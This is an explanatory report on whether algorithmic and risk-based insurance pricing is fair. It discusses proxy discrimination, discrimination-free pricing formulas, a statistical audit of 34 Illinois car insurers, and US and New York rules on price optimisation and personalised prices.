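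Surveys can't establish whether a factor predicts claims, and respondents are rarely asked what they would give up to stop insurers using it. Suppose the 60% of drivers with good credit scores pay £440 and the 40% with poor scores pay £540. If insurers stopped using the scores and nothing else changed, everyone would pay £480. Some of the drivers who would pay £40 more might reconsider whether credit scoring was unfair. The Dutch respondents rated one practice at a time and never faced such a trade-off.

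The wording of a question can also make data collection sound more or less attractive. *Most US drivers think they're safer than average, survey finds* (Recamara, 2026) reports that 89% of US drivers would share driving data with insurers for savings. According to Actuarial Post's *Third of drivers scared to claim on insurance*, only a quarter of British motor policyholders would share more of their data for more affordable premiums. The surveys covered different countries, but they also asked different questions, and "driving data" is much narrower than "more of their data". Companies that sell data services ran both surveys, and both questions mentioned a saving but not the possibility of a higher price. Because most of the American drivers thought they were safer than average, they probably expected a discount.

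Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues point out that people may also call a policy unfair but still buy it because it is cheaper. The researchers don't think policymakers should ban everything unpopular, and they give taxes as an example of something people dislike but the state needs. Majority approval isn't enough reason to allow a practice either, because most drivers might approve a surcharge on a small group they don't belong to.

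### Separate complaints

People who call a price unfair may be making quite different complaints, and solving one problem can leave the others untouched.

Some people object when a company profits from a customer's inertia or need. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Urges States to Follow Texas's Lead and Ban Price Optimization* says that price optimization raises premiums for loyal customers and for people who lack the time or ability to shop around, whatever their risk. A customer who never opens the renewal letter could usually save money by comparing quotes, but a driver with an unsettled claim may be unable to switch at all. Fairer Finance wants the FCA to stop insurers from significantly raising such a driver's premiums until the claim is settled.

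Companies can charge poor people more, either deliberately or as a side effect of how they set prices. One of the Dutch survey questions was based on a real case in which a life insurer deliberately charged more in poor neighbourhoods. The reason given in the question was that poorer people in the Netherlands die about seven years earlier and so pay premiums for a shorter time.

Charging more for monthly payment is a less obvious case, which the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the British professional body for actuaries, raised with a House of Lords committee in June 2026. Insurers can cancel a policy when the customer stops paying, so they take little credit risk on instalments. The IFoA thinks part of the extra charge probably reflects higher claims among people who pay monthly. Paying monthly doesn't cause accidents, so the IFoA sees it as a proxy for having less money. A poor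 household may therefore pay more even if its members drive carefully.

People also object to pricing based on data with no understandable link to risk. In 2015 the Dutch consumers' association found that some car insurers charged more if a house number included a letter, such as 10A. In Radboud University's *Consumers consider price discrimination by insurers to be unfair*, Van Bekkum suggests that a very high house number, for example, may indicate a block of flats, which an algorithm may associate with crime. This explanation makes the link easier to understand, but it may make customers even angrier, because it means the insurer is charging them for what it assumes about their neighbours.

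Some people object to being judged by how others in their group behave. Promovendum, a Dutch insurer, markets its policies to graduates because its records show that they make fewer claims. It doesn't directly refuse everyone else, but a careful driver who left school at 16 may reasonably resent the implication that they are more likely to claim. Dutch respondents disliked all policies reserved for particular groups, and it made little difference whether the group was lawyers or unemployed people.

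Customers also object to factors they can't change. If someone hits a parked car, its owner can't undo the accident and probably couldn't have prevented it. Fairer Finance wants to ban higher premiums after such accidents. An insurer might reply that people with non-fault accidents make more claims later, perhaps because they park on busier streets. Even if that's true, the owner is paying more because of someone else's mistake.

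Insurers may hide the reason for a price, which makes it almost impossible to contest. According to Fairer Finance, British insurers don't have to reveal which factors they use or how much weight each has. A customer who suspects that her email address raised her quote could try again with a different address, but an insurer may treat repeated changes to an application as a sign of fraud. Fairer Finance wants the FCA to let people experiment without that risk. Secrecy can harm customers even when every factor is reasonable, because they can't correct errors they don't know about. According to Van Bekkum, some algorithms produce price differences that the insurers themselves can't explain.

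### Why discrimination law may not cover algorithmic groups

Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, examines whether discrimination law protects "algorithmic groups", which AI systems create or use to make decisions. These groups may be familiar, such as dog owners, gamblers or single parents, or meaningless to a human observer, such as people grouped by mouse movements and browsing patterns. Existing law may apply if membership closely follows ethnicity or another protected trait, but Wachter considers such a link rare in practice. Wachter also writes that the European Court of Justice has long opposed adding new protected traits.

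People who live at addresses like 10A have no shared history of oppression, and nobody thinks of them as a community. They can move, at least in theory. An insurer that charges them more doesn't regard them as inferior, an attitude Wachter finds central to the law's idea of discrimination. Some legal scholars think the law should reduce inequality between groups, but it would be hard to show that these residents are a disadvantaged group in that sense.

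Wachter argues that the law should protect algorithmic groups anyway, because their members suffer the same harm as the people it already protects. They lose access to important goods and services, and they can't plan their lives around rules they can't see or influence. In practice, membership of the group is as hard to change as an inborn trait, which Wachter calls artificial immutability. It has five sources, here with examples from insurance:

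- Opacity: a customer doesn't know that the insurer uses their email address.
- Vagueness: the insurer says that "online behaviour" matters, but not which behaviour or how much.
- Instability: a shopping habit that lowered the quote last year raises it this year.
- Involuntariness and invisibility: a website records how the customer moves the mouse, without the customer noticing.
- Lack of a social concept: the model groups people by a pattern of clicks that has no name.

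Wachter proposes that the criteria for a decision should be stable, transparent and ethically acceptable, and should have a proven or at least intuitive link to the decision. Under this proposal, they should also depend only on things people can control, with exceptions such as genuine job requirements.

This standard would be difficult to apply to insurance. Nobody controls their age, yet age helps predict claims, so insurers would need a large exception for one of their most useful factors. An insurer with enough data might also prove a link between claims and addresses like 10A. The dispute would then be about whether the factor is ethically acceptable, which is the question people already disagree on.

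Under the theory, secrecy and lack of control are also versions of the same problem, but they need different remedies. A customer who learns that one email provider leads to higher quotes can easily open another account. An explanation would do very little for the resident of 10A, who can't easily change address. Consumer or data-protection law might deal with secret criteria without extending discrimination law to every group a computer can define, but it would have to give customers a real way to challenge a price.

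Wachter writes that AI makes the standard "effectively impossible to meet in practice", which seems too strong for insurance. According to IFoA, insurers still mostly use models trained on fixed sets of past data, and staff validate, approve and periodically update these models. Such a model can remain stable for the length of a policy, and the insurer could publish the factors it uses. Wachter's objection applies much better to a system that continually changes its own prices, which IFoA agrees would be considerably harder for insurers to govern.

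### The case for accurate prices

Actuarial fairness means matching each premium as closely as possible to the customer's expected cost. Under solidarity, people at lower risk help pay for those at higher risk. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (2022) describes how new technology has led people to consider individualised prices fairer than pooled ones.

Actuarial fairness has moral appeal. If one driver costs £300 a year to insure and another costs £500, a uniform price of £400 makes the first driver, who may be the poorer of the two, pay £100 towards the second's claims. A single insurer would also struggle to keep that price, because a competitor could offer the first driver £350, leaving the original insurer with a customer who pays £400 and costs £500. The IFoA calls this adverse selection and sees it as a strong reason for insurers to price risk accurately.

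Risk-based prices can also encourage careful behaviour, but only if customers know what lowers the price and can act on it. A discount for gentle braking might prevent accidents if drivers know about it, but a surcharge for living at number 10A won't. This incentive is the best argument for accurate prices, but it justifies some factors much more strongly than others. It is also a reason to give customers the control and openness that Wachter wants.

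Better data may also widen access. An insurer that can't tell careful 18-year-olds from reckless ones might refuse them all, whereas trackers could let it insure the careful ones at a price they can afford. But the IFoA accepts that more precise pricing raises premiums for the people at highest risk, and that cover for some severe risks may become unaffordable or unavailable. It cites research by the charity Fair4All Finance, which found that 24% of people in financially vulnerable circumstances have no insurance or protection product, compared with 16% nationally, though many factors other than precise pricing could explain that gap.

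#### Who should pay for solidarity

Deegan, the campaigner who wants independent audits of insurers' prices, argues that poor areas are riskier partly because governments have underinvested in them. *Unfair by design* (Deegan, 2026) describes car-insurance pricing as consistent with actuarial principles but socially regressive. She points to Wales, where a 20mph default speed limit took effect in 2023. The insurer Esure later reported a 20% fall in vehicle damage claims there and began reducing premiums. Other changes may have contributed to the fall, but the example shows why a driver's risk doesn't depend only on the driver.

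James Daley of Fairer Finance makes a broader case for solidarity. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Fairer Finance (2026) compares insurance with the National Health Service, which pools risk completely and charges people according to income. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because the health service relies on compulsory taxes, while a car insurer that did the same alone would lose its low-risk customers to competitors.

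Solidarity needs a rule or fund that covers the whole market. The IFoA prefers targeted schemes such as Flood Re, which makes home insurance more affordable in areas at risk of flooding, to broad limits on risk-based pricing. Deegan wants a similar scheme for cars, with a temporary levy and a government commitment to reduce the risks. An analysis commissioned by the IFoA advised against this because car premiums reflect many connected factors rather than a single danger like flooding. Deegan thinks actuaries could solve this problem because their models already separate a driver's behaviour from their surroundings.

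The IFoA says that how far to depart from risk-based prices is a matter of public policy, not actuarial science. Daley reports that the FCA also sees insurance pricing as a social issue on which it needs direction from Parliament.

### The average of a chosen group

Insurers don't know each customer's risk, although the defence of accurate prices assumes they do. They pool drivers' records because "an individual's true level of risk cannot be observed directly", as the IFoA puts it.

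Even a clean record is only weak evidence that a driver is safe. Suppose half of an insurer's drivers average one claim every 20 years and the other half average three claims over the same period. After five years, about 78% of the safer drivers and 47% of the riskier ones will have made no claims, so 38% of the drivers with a clean record will belong to the riskier half.

The insurer must also decide which people count as similar. Imagine it has four groups of 100 drivers. Young drivers cost it an average of £1,000 each in the city and £600 in villages, while older drivers cost £400 in the city and £200 in villages. The table shows what a 22-year-old in a village would pay, leaving out expenses and profit.

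| How the insurer groups its drivers | Her price |
|---|---|
| All together | £550 |
| By age | £800 |
| By area | £400 |
| By age and area | £600 |

Each method brings in £220,000, exactly enough to pay all the claims, and each price is an accurate average for its group. The insurer can defend £600 as the most precise of the four, but adding her occupation or mileage would change the figure again. As more factors are added, the groups eventually become too small to give reliable averages. Even then, careful drivers in each group would be paying for careless ones.

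This is a good reply to anyone who claims that a risk-based premium is simply what a person deserves to pay. The averages are still useful. If the insurer charged everyone £550, older village drivers would pay £350 more than they cost on average, and they could fairly ask why. But the reply does show that people choose the groups, and that they can reject a useful factor for other reasons, such as its effect on the poor, if they accept the cost to other customers. The IFoA largely agrees, since it expects future disputes to be about which predictive factors society considers acceptable.

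Trackers reduce the problem but don't remove it. The insurer observes how someone drives, but it still has to estimate the cost from other people who drive similarly. It may also consider the time of day and the light, so a nurse on night shifts could pay more for a working pattern she didn't choose. Van Bekkum, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Heskes conclude in *AI, insurance, discrimination and unfair differentiation* that nobody can yet say whether pricing by behaviour is fairer than pricing by more personal data. Pricing by behaviour also requires customers to accept closer monitoring.

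### What the defence doesn't cover

The argument for accurate prices applies to differences in expected cost, even some that customers resent. Daley complains that insurers penalise people for "their propensity to claim, not their underlying risk". Suppose two drivers are equally likely to scrape a car, but one pays for a £300 repair herself and the other claims. The second driver costs the insurer more, so charging her a higher premium is consistent with actuarial fairness. But she may have claimed only because she didn't have £300, so the complaint about poverty still applies.

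The argument doesn't support margin optimisation. Drivers A and B in the earlier example cost the insurer the same, but its most profitable prices for them were £90 apart. The £90 difference doesn't cover any additional risk, stop careful drivers from subsidising careless ones or reward safe driving. Margin optimisation can even make a safer driver pay more than a riskier one. If a loyal driver costs the insurer £400 and pays a £180 margin, while a riskier driver who shops around costs £480 and pays a £60 margin, the safer driver pays £580 and the riskier one £540.

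A company can defend such margins on other grounds, for example by arguing that low prices for some customers bring in people who wouldn't otherwise buy, or that targeted discounts increase competition. Those arguments need evidence about who gains and who loses, which an accurate model of claims doesn't provide.

Which? (2026), a consumer group, complained to the Treasury Committee that insurers use data unrelated to risk, such as buying habits. An insurer might be able to show that some buying habits help its model predict claims, and could then defend using them to set the risk price. That wouldn't justify using them again to set the margin.

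Which? also wants a law to stop insurers from basing prices on how likely a customer is to renew or negotiate. On cost alone, a customer who is likely to renew should get a lower price, not a higher one, because a renewal brings no new referral fee.

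## Rules on the data insurers may use and tests for indirect discrimination

Several US states already tell insurers not to base premiums on how likely a customer is to renew, and the consumer group Which? wants a British law against the same practice. Regulators can forbid a pricing practice like this or the use of particular data, such as the driver's sex. They can also require insurers to test whether their prices differ between protected groups, or to document their models and make senior managers accountable for them. Colorado now requires this documentation from car insurers but hasn't yet written the tests.

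### US limits on margin optimisation

US regulators call margin optimisation "price optimization", and states have acted against it by issuing bulletins that interpret existing insurance laws, which prohibit rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. According to the law firm Bressler's *Price optimization has been addressed in 18 jurisdictions to date*, this means insurers must treat similar risks similarly and base rates on the costs of the risk. An insurer seems to break that rule if it charges two drivers who pose the same risk different amounts because one is less likely to switch insurers.

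Vermont's regulator told insurers in June 2015 that they could not adjust personal premiums for reasons unrelated to risk. It also required them to disclose in every rate filing whether they used factors such as price elasticity, or how strongly customers react to price (Insurance Journal, 2015). Three months later, Rhode Island gave insurers 60 days to remove price optimization from their filings, though its insurance superintendent said the term had no universally accepted definition, according to Insurance Journal.

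Definitions of price optimization still vary. In September 2026, Texas reminded home and car insurers that the practice was illegal. The Texas Department of Insurance's *TDI issues guidance to safeguard consumers from discriminatory pricing* (2026) describes it as using factors that aren't based on risk. The definition in WTAW's *Texas Department of Insurance Reminds Insurers That Texas Prohibits Discriminatory Rates* also lets premiums reflect the company's expenses. The second definition is more workable because an insurer that pays a fee to find a new customer has that cost to recover.

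An insurer that phases in a large increase over several years charges some customers less than their estimated risk price, perhaps only to spare them a sudden rise. Regulators in each state decide how much such adjustment to accept, according to NAIC (2021), the association of state insurance regulators. Maryland rejected Allstate's plan to move customers only part of the way to their new prices, but another state might have accepted it.

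Nobody outside the industry knows how common price optimization is now. West Virginia's insurance commissioner, Erin Hunter, issued a bulletin in October 2026 saying that some insurers "may be using" it. *Is Price Optimization Raising its Head Again?* (Rabb, 2026) reports that she did not explain what prompted the warning. The Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, told Rabb that no US home or car insurer uses price optimization, and State Farm denied using it.

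A ban on a pricing practice is hard to enforce if the insurer can describe the variable it uses as a measure of risk. For example, the insurer could put shopping behaviour into its claims model and leave the margin model out of its filing. Vermont's disclosure rule helps a little, because an insurer that hides its use of price elasticity has also made a false filing.

### Bans on particular factors

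A regulator can check more easily whether an insurer uses a named piece of data. In September 2026, California's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, proposed banning the use of marital status in setting car-insurance rates, according to Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026). In November, Missouri proposed a ban on surcharges for drivers who were not at fault in an accident. Insurers there would also have to justify all their rates actuarially by 2028, as Romero (2026) reported in *Missouri targets not-at-fault surcharges in auto rate overhaul*. The surcharge ban, like the one Fairer Finance wants in Britain, involves no protected trait and would apply even if the surcharge reflected risk.

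Jurisdictions differ on which factors insurers may use to set prices. The Texas regulator lists age and gender among the common factors in car insurance, while the EU's Gender Directive bans insurers from pricing by gender. Many European insurers therefore don't collect customers' gender, according to *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026). The paper also warns that unisex prices in life and health insurance can hide real differences in risk and encourage adverse selection.

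The larger problem for a ban is indirect discrimination, in which a company applies the same rule to everyone but the rule disadvantages a protected group. An insurer that deletes ethnicity from its data can still charge some ethnic groups more on average if it uses postcodes to set prices.

### Two areas and a deleted trait

Suppose drivers in group A cost an insurer £300 a year each and drivers in group B cost £500, wherever they live. The groups are equally large. Group B makes up 80% of drivers in the north of a city and 20% in the south. The law forbids the insurer to use group membership, so it prices by area instead:

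$$\text{north}=0.8\times500+0.2\times300=£460$$

$$\text{south}=0.2\times500+0.8\times300=£340$$

The north is no more dangerous than the south, since a driver from either group would cost an insurer the same in both. The £120 difference comes entirely from the mix of groups in each region. Group B drivers now pay £436 on average and group A drivers £364, so the ban has cut the gap between the groups from £200 to £72. Oddly, it also makes a group A driver in the north pay £120 more than one in the south, because more of their neighbours are in group B.

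Lim, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance*, set out the general reason, which comes from earlier work by Lindholm and co-authors. If $z$ is the permitted data and $s$ is the protected trait, a model without the trait estimates

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid z]=\sum_s \mu(z,s)\,P(s\mid z)$$

$Y$ is the claims cost, $\mu(z,s)$ is the expected cost for someone with data $z$ and trait $s$, and $P(s\mid z)$ is the chance that someone with that data has that trait. The trait is not an input to the model, but the model infers it from the permitted data. This affects prices only if the trait is linked to costs and the permitted data helps predict the trait. If both areas had the same mix of groups, both prices would be £400.

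### The discrimination-free price

Lindholm and co-authors proposed a correction in 2022. The insurer first fits a model that includes the trait, then averages the results using weights that don't depend on the customer's other data:

$$\mu^*(z)=\sum_s \mu(z,s)\,P^*(s)$$

$P^*(s)$ is the weight the insurer gives to group $s$, and the group's share of all drivers is a natural choice. Here each group gets a weight of one half, so the price in both areas is $0.5\times300+0.5\times500=£400$.

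| How the insurer sets the price | Average for group A | Average for group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| By group | £300 | £500 | £200 |
| By area, with group deleted | £364 | £436 | £72 |
| Discrimination-free formula | £400 | £400 | £0 |

Lindholm's formula doesn't always make the groups' average prices equal. Suppose worse roads in the north add £60 to every driver's expected claims there. Pricing by area now gives £520 in the north and £340 in the south. The formula gives £460 and £400, a difference equal to the extra claims from the roads. Group B drivers still pay £36 more on average because more of them live in the north. The formula removes only the part of the area price that stands in for the trait, so it doesn't address the objection that poor areas shouldn't be charged more for bad roads.

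The corrected prices may also fail to cover claims. If the roads instead raise everyone's costs by 20%, as they would in the multiplicative models that car insurers use, the formula brings in £440 per driver, while claims average £446. In *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, Miao and Pesenti (2026) propose a related method with a condition meant to ensure that premiums cover losses on average. They also use the protected traits to estimate losses, but then make the price insensitive to changes in those traits.

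#### Who pays and who supplies the data

Group A drivers cost £300 to insure and pay £400, so they subsidise group B. Like other forms of solidarity, this subsidy needs a rule that applies to all insurers. Otherwise, competitors that still priced by area would charge £340 in the south and take the insurer's customers there.

To make the correction, the insurer also has to know the group of at least some past customers, or it can't fit $\mu(z,s)$. It doesn't have to know a new customer's group, because the final price is the same for both groups. British insurers told the FCA that they don't collect ethnicity, and many European insurers don't collect gender. A law intended to keep insurers from using a trait can therefore leave them unable to correct for its proxies. Lim and colleagues cite later versions of the method for cases where data on the trait is incomplete or missing.

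### Colorado's records and missing tests

Colorado requires insurers to check their own models for discrimination. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended the state's rules beyond life insurers to car and health insurers, starting on 15 October 2025. The rules cover external consumer data that supplements or replaces traditional factors. For car insurers, this data includes credit scores, social media habits, locations, purchases, home ownership, education, court records and data from trackers in the car.

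An insurer that uses such data must have its board, or a board committee, oversee the models. It must set up a group with staff from departments such as law, actuarial work, data science and marketing. It must also keep a current inventory of every external data source and model, with its purpose and outputs, and monitor whether the models' performance drifts. It remains responsible for any score it buys from an outside supplier. Each July an officer must sign a report of at most ten pages confirming that the insurer complies, or the insurer must submit a plan to correct the problem. Penalties include fines and the loss of its licence.

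These duties make it harder for an insurer to say that nobody knew what a model was doing, but they don't define what price gap is too large. The regulation leaves that to tests that the Colorado Division of Insurance has yet to adopt for any type of insurer. In April 2025, the Division was taking comments on what data to request from car insurers so that it could develop a test for them, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Feedback on the Template and Requested Data for the Colorado Data Call* (2025). In its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the Division excused life insurers from describing test results in their 2024 and 2025 reports but expected them to do so afterwards. A new version in June 2026 extended the waiver to car and health insurers and removed the end date, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. Car insurers therefore did not have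 to describe any test for racial discrimination in their first annual reports, which were due in July 2026.

Other regulators also rely on governance. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Commissioner’s Bulletin # B-0003-26* (2026) reminds companies that existing law applies to decisions made or supported by AI, and sets out how the department expects them to govern the technology. Britain's Consumer Duty depends on firms' own assessments of whether customers get fair value.

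#### What a test might look like

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) describes a test that Colorado drafted for life insurers in 2023. An insurer that doesn't know its customers' race estimates the probability of each race from their first name, surname and address. It then checks whether premiums differ by race, and may adjust for a limited set of approved factors. A difference counts against the insurer only if it is statistically significant and exceeds 5% of the average premium.

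The test result can depend on which factors the regulator lets insurers adjust for. In the two-area example, group B pays £72 more on average, which is 18% of the average premium and far above the limit. But if the insurer may adjust for area, the adjusted gap is zero, because both groups pay the same within each area. Boonen and colleagues point out that, in general, if every permitted variable counts as a legitimate adjustment, the test requires only that insurers delete the trait.

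New York's financial regulator took a similar approach in a circular it proposed in January 2024. According to Huang and Hooker's summary, insurers would have to identify the variables that cause different outcomes for protected groups and show that these variables are not unlawful proxies. The regulator listed several statistics for measuring the differences but did not say whether to adjust them for risk, so two insurers with the same prices could have reported quite different gaps.

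### An audit of 34 Illinois insurers

Huang and Hooker tried tests of this kind on car-insurance quotes that ProPublica published in 2017. The quotes come from 34 insurers in 923 Illinois zip codes, and all are for the same invented driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry. The study defines minority zip codes as those where at least half the residents were not white, and 104 qualified. Quotes there averaged \$482 a year, 35.5% more than the \$356 average elsewhere, although the state's figures for average claims were only 11.6% higher.

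#### Conditional parity

Conditional parity requires groups to pay the same average price once the auditor has adjusted for legitimate risk factors. For each insurer, the study fitted

$$\ln P_z=\alpha+\beta A_z+\gamma\ln R_z+\psi C_z+r_z$$

$P_z$ is the quote in zip code $z$, $A_z$ is 1 for a minority zip code and 0 otherwise, $R_z$ is the state's figure for average claims per insured vehicle, and $C_z$ marks zip codes in Chicago. $r_z$ is the part of the price that the other terms don't explain. For Metropolitan Property and Casualty, $\beta$ was 0.356, which means its quotes were about 43% higher in minority zip codes than in others with the same recorded risk.

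The gap was positive at all 34 insurers. Applied to the average quote of \$370 across all insurers, it ranged from \$34 to \$158 a year, with a median of about \$80.

Under an ordinary significance test, an insurer counts as fair unless the data shows otherwise, so an insurer with few customers can pass because it has too little data. Huang and Hooker instead pass an insurer only if the whole confidence interval for its gap lies within a tolerance. If the interval is too wide, the result is "insufficient information". All 34 insurers failed this test, which required the gap to be at most 5% of the average premium, or \$18.51, and the ratio between the two prices to be no more extreme than 0.80.

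The result depends on the stricter limit. By the ratio alone, half the insurers would have passed, because their confidence intervals lie entirely within the permitted band. A regulator would have to decide whether 5% or roughly 20% is an acceptable difference, which can't be determined statistically. The 34 results are also not fully independent. For example, four of the companies belong to Geico, and two State Farm companies have identical figures.

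#### Why ordinary standard errors fail

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if the auditor drew a different sample. The usual formula assumes that prices scatter randomly around the fitted line, and equally everywhere. But an insurer's system gives the same driver the same quote every time, so the differences between the quotes and the fitted line aren't random. They come from pricing factors that a three-variable model omits, such as the insurer's own territories, and they may be larger in minority zip codes than in others.

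The study therefore used a "sandwich" formula, which lets the size of prediction errors vary with the characteristics of the zip code. The corrected standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones, so no single adjustment would have corrected them all. The correction changed none of the conditional-parity test results because the gaps were large, but it would matter more for an insurer close to the limit. The formula still treats zip codes as independent, though neighbouring ones probably have similar prices.

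#### The coefficient-shift test

A second test looks for proxies. The auditor estimates how strongly prices follow a suspected proxy, then adds the protected trait to the model and estimates it again:

$$\Delta=\phi-\phi'$$

The coefficient on the suspected proxy is $\phi$ when the model omits the trait and $\phi'$ when the model includes it. A large difference between the two suggests that the variable was standing in for the trait. The only candidate proxy in the Illinois data was the state's figure for average claims.

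Both coefficients come from the same quotes, so most of their errors move together and cancel out in the difference. Standard practice ignores this and adds up their uncertainty as if they came from separate studies. Correcting for it cut the standard error by 92% on average. For Metropolitan Property and Casualty, the test statistic rose from 1.34 to 15.73, against a significance threshold of 1.645. The number of insurers with a significant shift rose from none to all 34. Huang and Hooker flagged the 16 whose coefficient also moved by more than 10%.

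| Insurer | Extra in minority zip codes | Coefficient shift | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Property and Casualty | \$158 | 12.5% | Yes |
| Farmers Automobile | \$127 | 22.2% | Yes |
| Metropolitan Group | \$120 | 9.3% | No |
| Geico Indemnity | \$70 | 10.2% | Yes |
| USAA Casualty | \$35 | 11.5% | Yes |
| Garrison | \$34 | 7.8% | No |

The test flags USAA Casualty, which has almost the smallest price gap, but not Metropolitan Group, which charges \$120 more in minority zip codes. This happens because the 10% rule divides the shift by how closely an insurer's prices follow the state's risk figure, so an insurer whose prices follow it only weakly is easier to flag. In this audit, the shift equals the insurer's $\beta$ from the conditional-parity model multiplied by a number that depends only on how minority zip codes overlap with recorded risk. That number is about 0.092 for every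 insurer because they all quoted in the same zip codes. The test therefore adds little independent evidence of discrimination to the price gaps.

The test can also miss a perfect proxy. In the two-area example without the bad roads, the price depends only on the area, so adding group membership to a model of prices leaves the £120 difference between north and south unchanged. In a model of claims, adding group membership cuts the difference from £120 to zero. The FTC modelled claims in this way in 2007 to study credit-based insurance scores. Colorado's 2023 draft applies the comparison to premiums and approval decisions, so it could miss the kind of proxy it is meant to catch.

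#### The limits of zip-code data

The quotes show what one invented driver would pay in different places, not what individual Black, Hispanic or white drivers pay. The audit adjusts only for recorded risk and location in Chicago. The risk figures are averages across insurers for 2012 to 2014, while the quotes date from 2017. An insurer whose own customers make more claims in a particular zip code could have good reason to charge more there. The industry made this objection to ProPublica's original analysis, and Huang and Hooker present their results as an illustration of the method, not a verdict on any company.

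The objection is credible because most of the gap between areas in Britain disappeared once the FCA adjusted for insurers' own estimates of claims. The Illinois gaps might also shrink if a regulator obtained the same data and adjusted for it. The gaps are still a strong reason for a regulator to request that data, especially from the insurers with gaps above \$100.

### Fair costs and unfair prices

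Many of the proposed corrections apply to the model of expected claims rather than to the final price customers pay. Huang and Hooker cite two working papers from 2025 which found that making the claims model fair doesn't necessarily make market outcomes fair, because customers' reactions and the insurer's choice of margin can undo the correction.

Suppose the insurer in the two-area example adopts the discrimination-free cost of £400 everywhere. Its margin model predicts that drivers in the north are less likely to shop around, perhaps because fewer companies quote there. The insurer therefore adds £120 in the north and £60 in the south, making the prices £520 and £460. Group B pays £508 on average and group A £472. The cost model would pass a fairness test, but group B still pays £36 more on average for reasons unrelated to claims.

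Even with a uniform margin, the correction can fail if low-cost drivers leave for an insurer that still prices by area. Boonen and colleagues compare several ways of making a claims model fairer but leave out competition and loyalty, so their results can't show which method would produce fairer premiums in practice.

A regulator can deal with part of this problem by testing the quotes that customers receive. Colorado's regulation allows this because it covers the use of external data in any insurance practice, not only in estimating risk. A ban on margin optimisation would also help, by directly removing the £60 difference in margins. The ban would work better alongside a test of the claims model, because bias in that model and differences in margin are separate problems and each rule addresses only one.

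### Customers outside the listed traits

Colorado requires insurers to have a framework for detecting unfair discrimination "with respect to race". A test for racial differences would not detect an insurer charging £90 more to every driver who is unlikely to switch if those drivers were equally common in every racial group. A ban on margin optimisation would protect those drivers, as would Britain's cap on renewal prices if the insurer added the charge at renewal.

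Neither kind of rule would help the resident of number 10A if the letter in the address predicted claims. The surcharge would be based on risk, so it wouldn't count as margin optimisation, and people of every race live in flats, so a test for racial discrimination wouldn't catch it. The rules wouldn't help a careful driver with a poor credit score either, unless a regulator specifically bans the use of credit scores or the scores differ enough between racial groups to fail a test.

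Colorado's governance rules offer these customers some help through a requirement that isn't limited to race. When external data leads to a decision against a customer, the insurer must have a process for giving them the information they need "to take meaningful action". This could help someone correct an error in their credit record, but a driver whose record is accurate would still have to pay the high premium after learning the reason for it.

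## Laws on personalised prices in shops and online

Colorado requires insurers to tell customers the reasons for some decisions that harm them, even if the price then stays the same. For personalised prices in shops, some lawmakers make sellers tell customers when they have used personal data to set a price. Others ban such prices and list the discounts that remain legal. New York State has a disclosure law and a pending ban, and New York City has passed a ban. All three leave out insurance, so none would change a car-insurance quote.

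### New York State's notice

New York State law requires businesses that use an algorithm and personal data to set a price to display this notice: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" (*New York's First-of-Its-Kind AI Law Takes on Personalized Pricing*). The law took effect on 10 November 2025 and was the first state law of its kind, according to Goodwin's *New York Enacts Legislation Requiring the Disclosure of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025).

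The law, as published by the New York State Senate, defines personal data as any data that identifies a particular consumer or device, or that someone could reasonably link to one. The definition excludes location data that a taxi or ride-hailing company uses only to calculate a fare from the trip's distance and duration.

Discounts can also require the notice. Data Protection Report's *New York's algorithmic pricing law* (2025) gives a likely example, a company that texts individual discounts to members of its loyalty scheme. A customer who gets \$10 off would therefore see the same sentence as one who pays \$10 extra. Neither could learn from it which data the company used, or whether the price went up or down.

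The National Retail Federation, a trade group, challenged the law as a violation of free speech, but a federal court dismissed the case. According to Data Protection Report, the court noted that businesses must give the notice only if they choose to use personalised prices. It also thought that finding space for the notice was not a serious problem, because most of the advertising involved is electronic.

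The state's attorney general, Letitia James, enforces the law, with penalties of up to \$1,000 per violation. She wrote to Instacart about its price tests and, according to the law firm Proskauer, questioned whether its notices were clear enough and suggested that some pages had none. Instacart has said the test prices were random. Even so, a company would probably have to recognise a shopper's account or device to keep showing them the same price, and data linked to either counts as personal data. Whether this means using the data to set the price is debatable.

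### New York City's bill

New York City's council voted 44 to 5 on 12 November 2026 for a bill to ban surveillance pricing. According to *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026), the bill bans offering customers different prices for the same product if an algorithm using personal data wholly or partly sets those prices. Because the ban covers prices only partly set by an algorithm, a company couldn't avoid it just by having a manager approve them. The bill covers businesses based in the city and those elsewhere that sell to consumers there.

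Its definition of personal data is almost the same as in the state's disclosure law, but its exception for location is different. A company may use a location the customer provided to calculate a trip or delivery fee, or to assess local supply and demand, so a ride-hailing app could still charge everyone in a busy area more.

The bill allows two main kinds of personalised discount, and the company must clearly disclose both:

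- A loyalty scheme can put members in different tiers based on what they have bought. Customers must have chosen to join, and the company can't combine their purchase history with other personal data.
- A company can give discounts to groups such as veterans, older people and teachers, or for a customer's birthday, but the customer has to volunteer the information. A shop can't infer that someone is a teacher from what they browse.

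Insurance is exempt, as are prices based on a credit report's assessment of creditworthiness and prices that federal or state law requires or expressly authorises.

These exceptions don't depend on whether a price difference reflects cost or willingness to pay. The version introduced in May exempted price differences tied to the actual cost of providing a product, according to NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing*, but descriptions of the final text don't list that exemption. Suppose a clothes shop charges \$5 more to customers who return most of what they order, because returns cost it money. The bill would apparently ban the surcharge, even though a car insurer can charge more to customers who are expensive to insure.

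#### Asking which data a company used

A business that offers personalised discounts must give customers who shop in the city a way to ask which personal data it considered in setting a price, and how. This is more useful than the state's one-sentence notice, since a customer who learns she paid full price because she buys every month could change her habits or complain.

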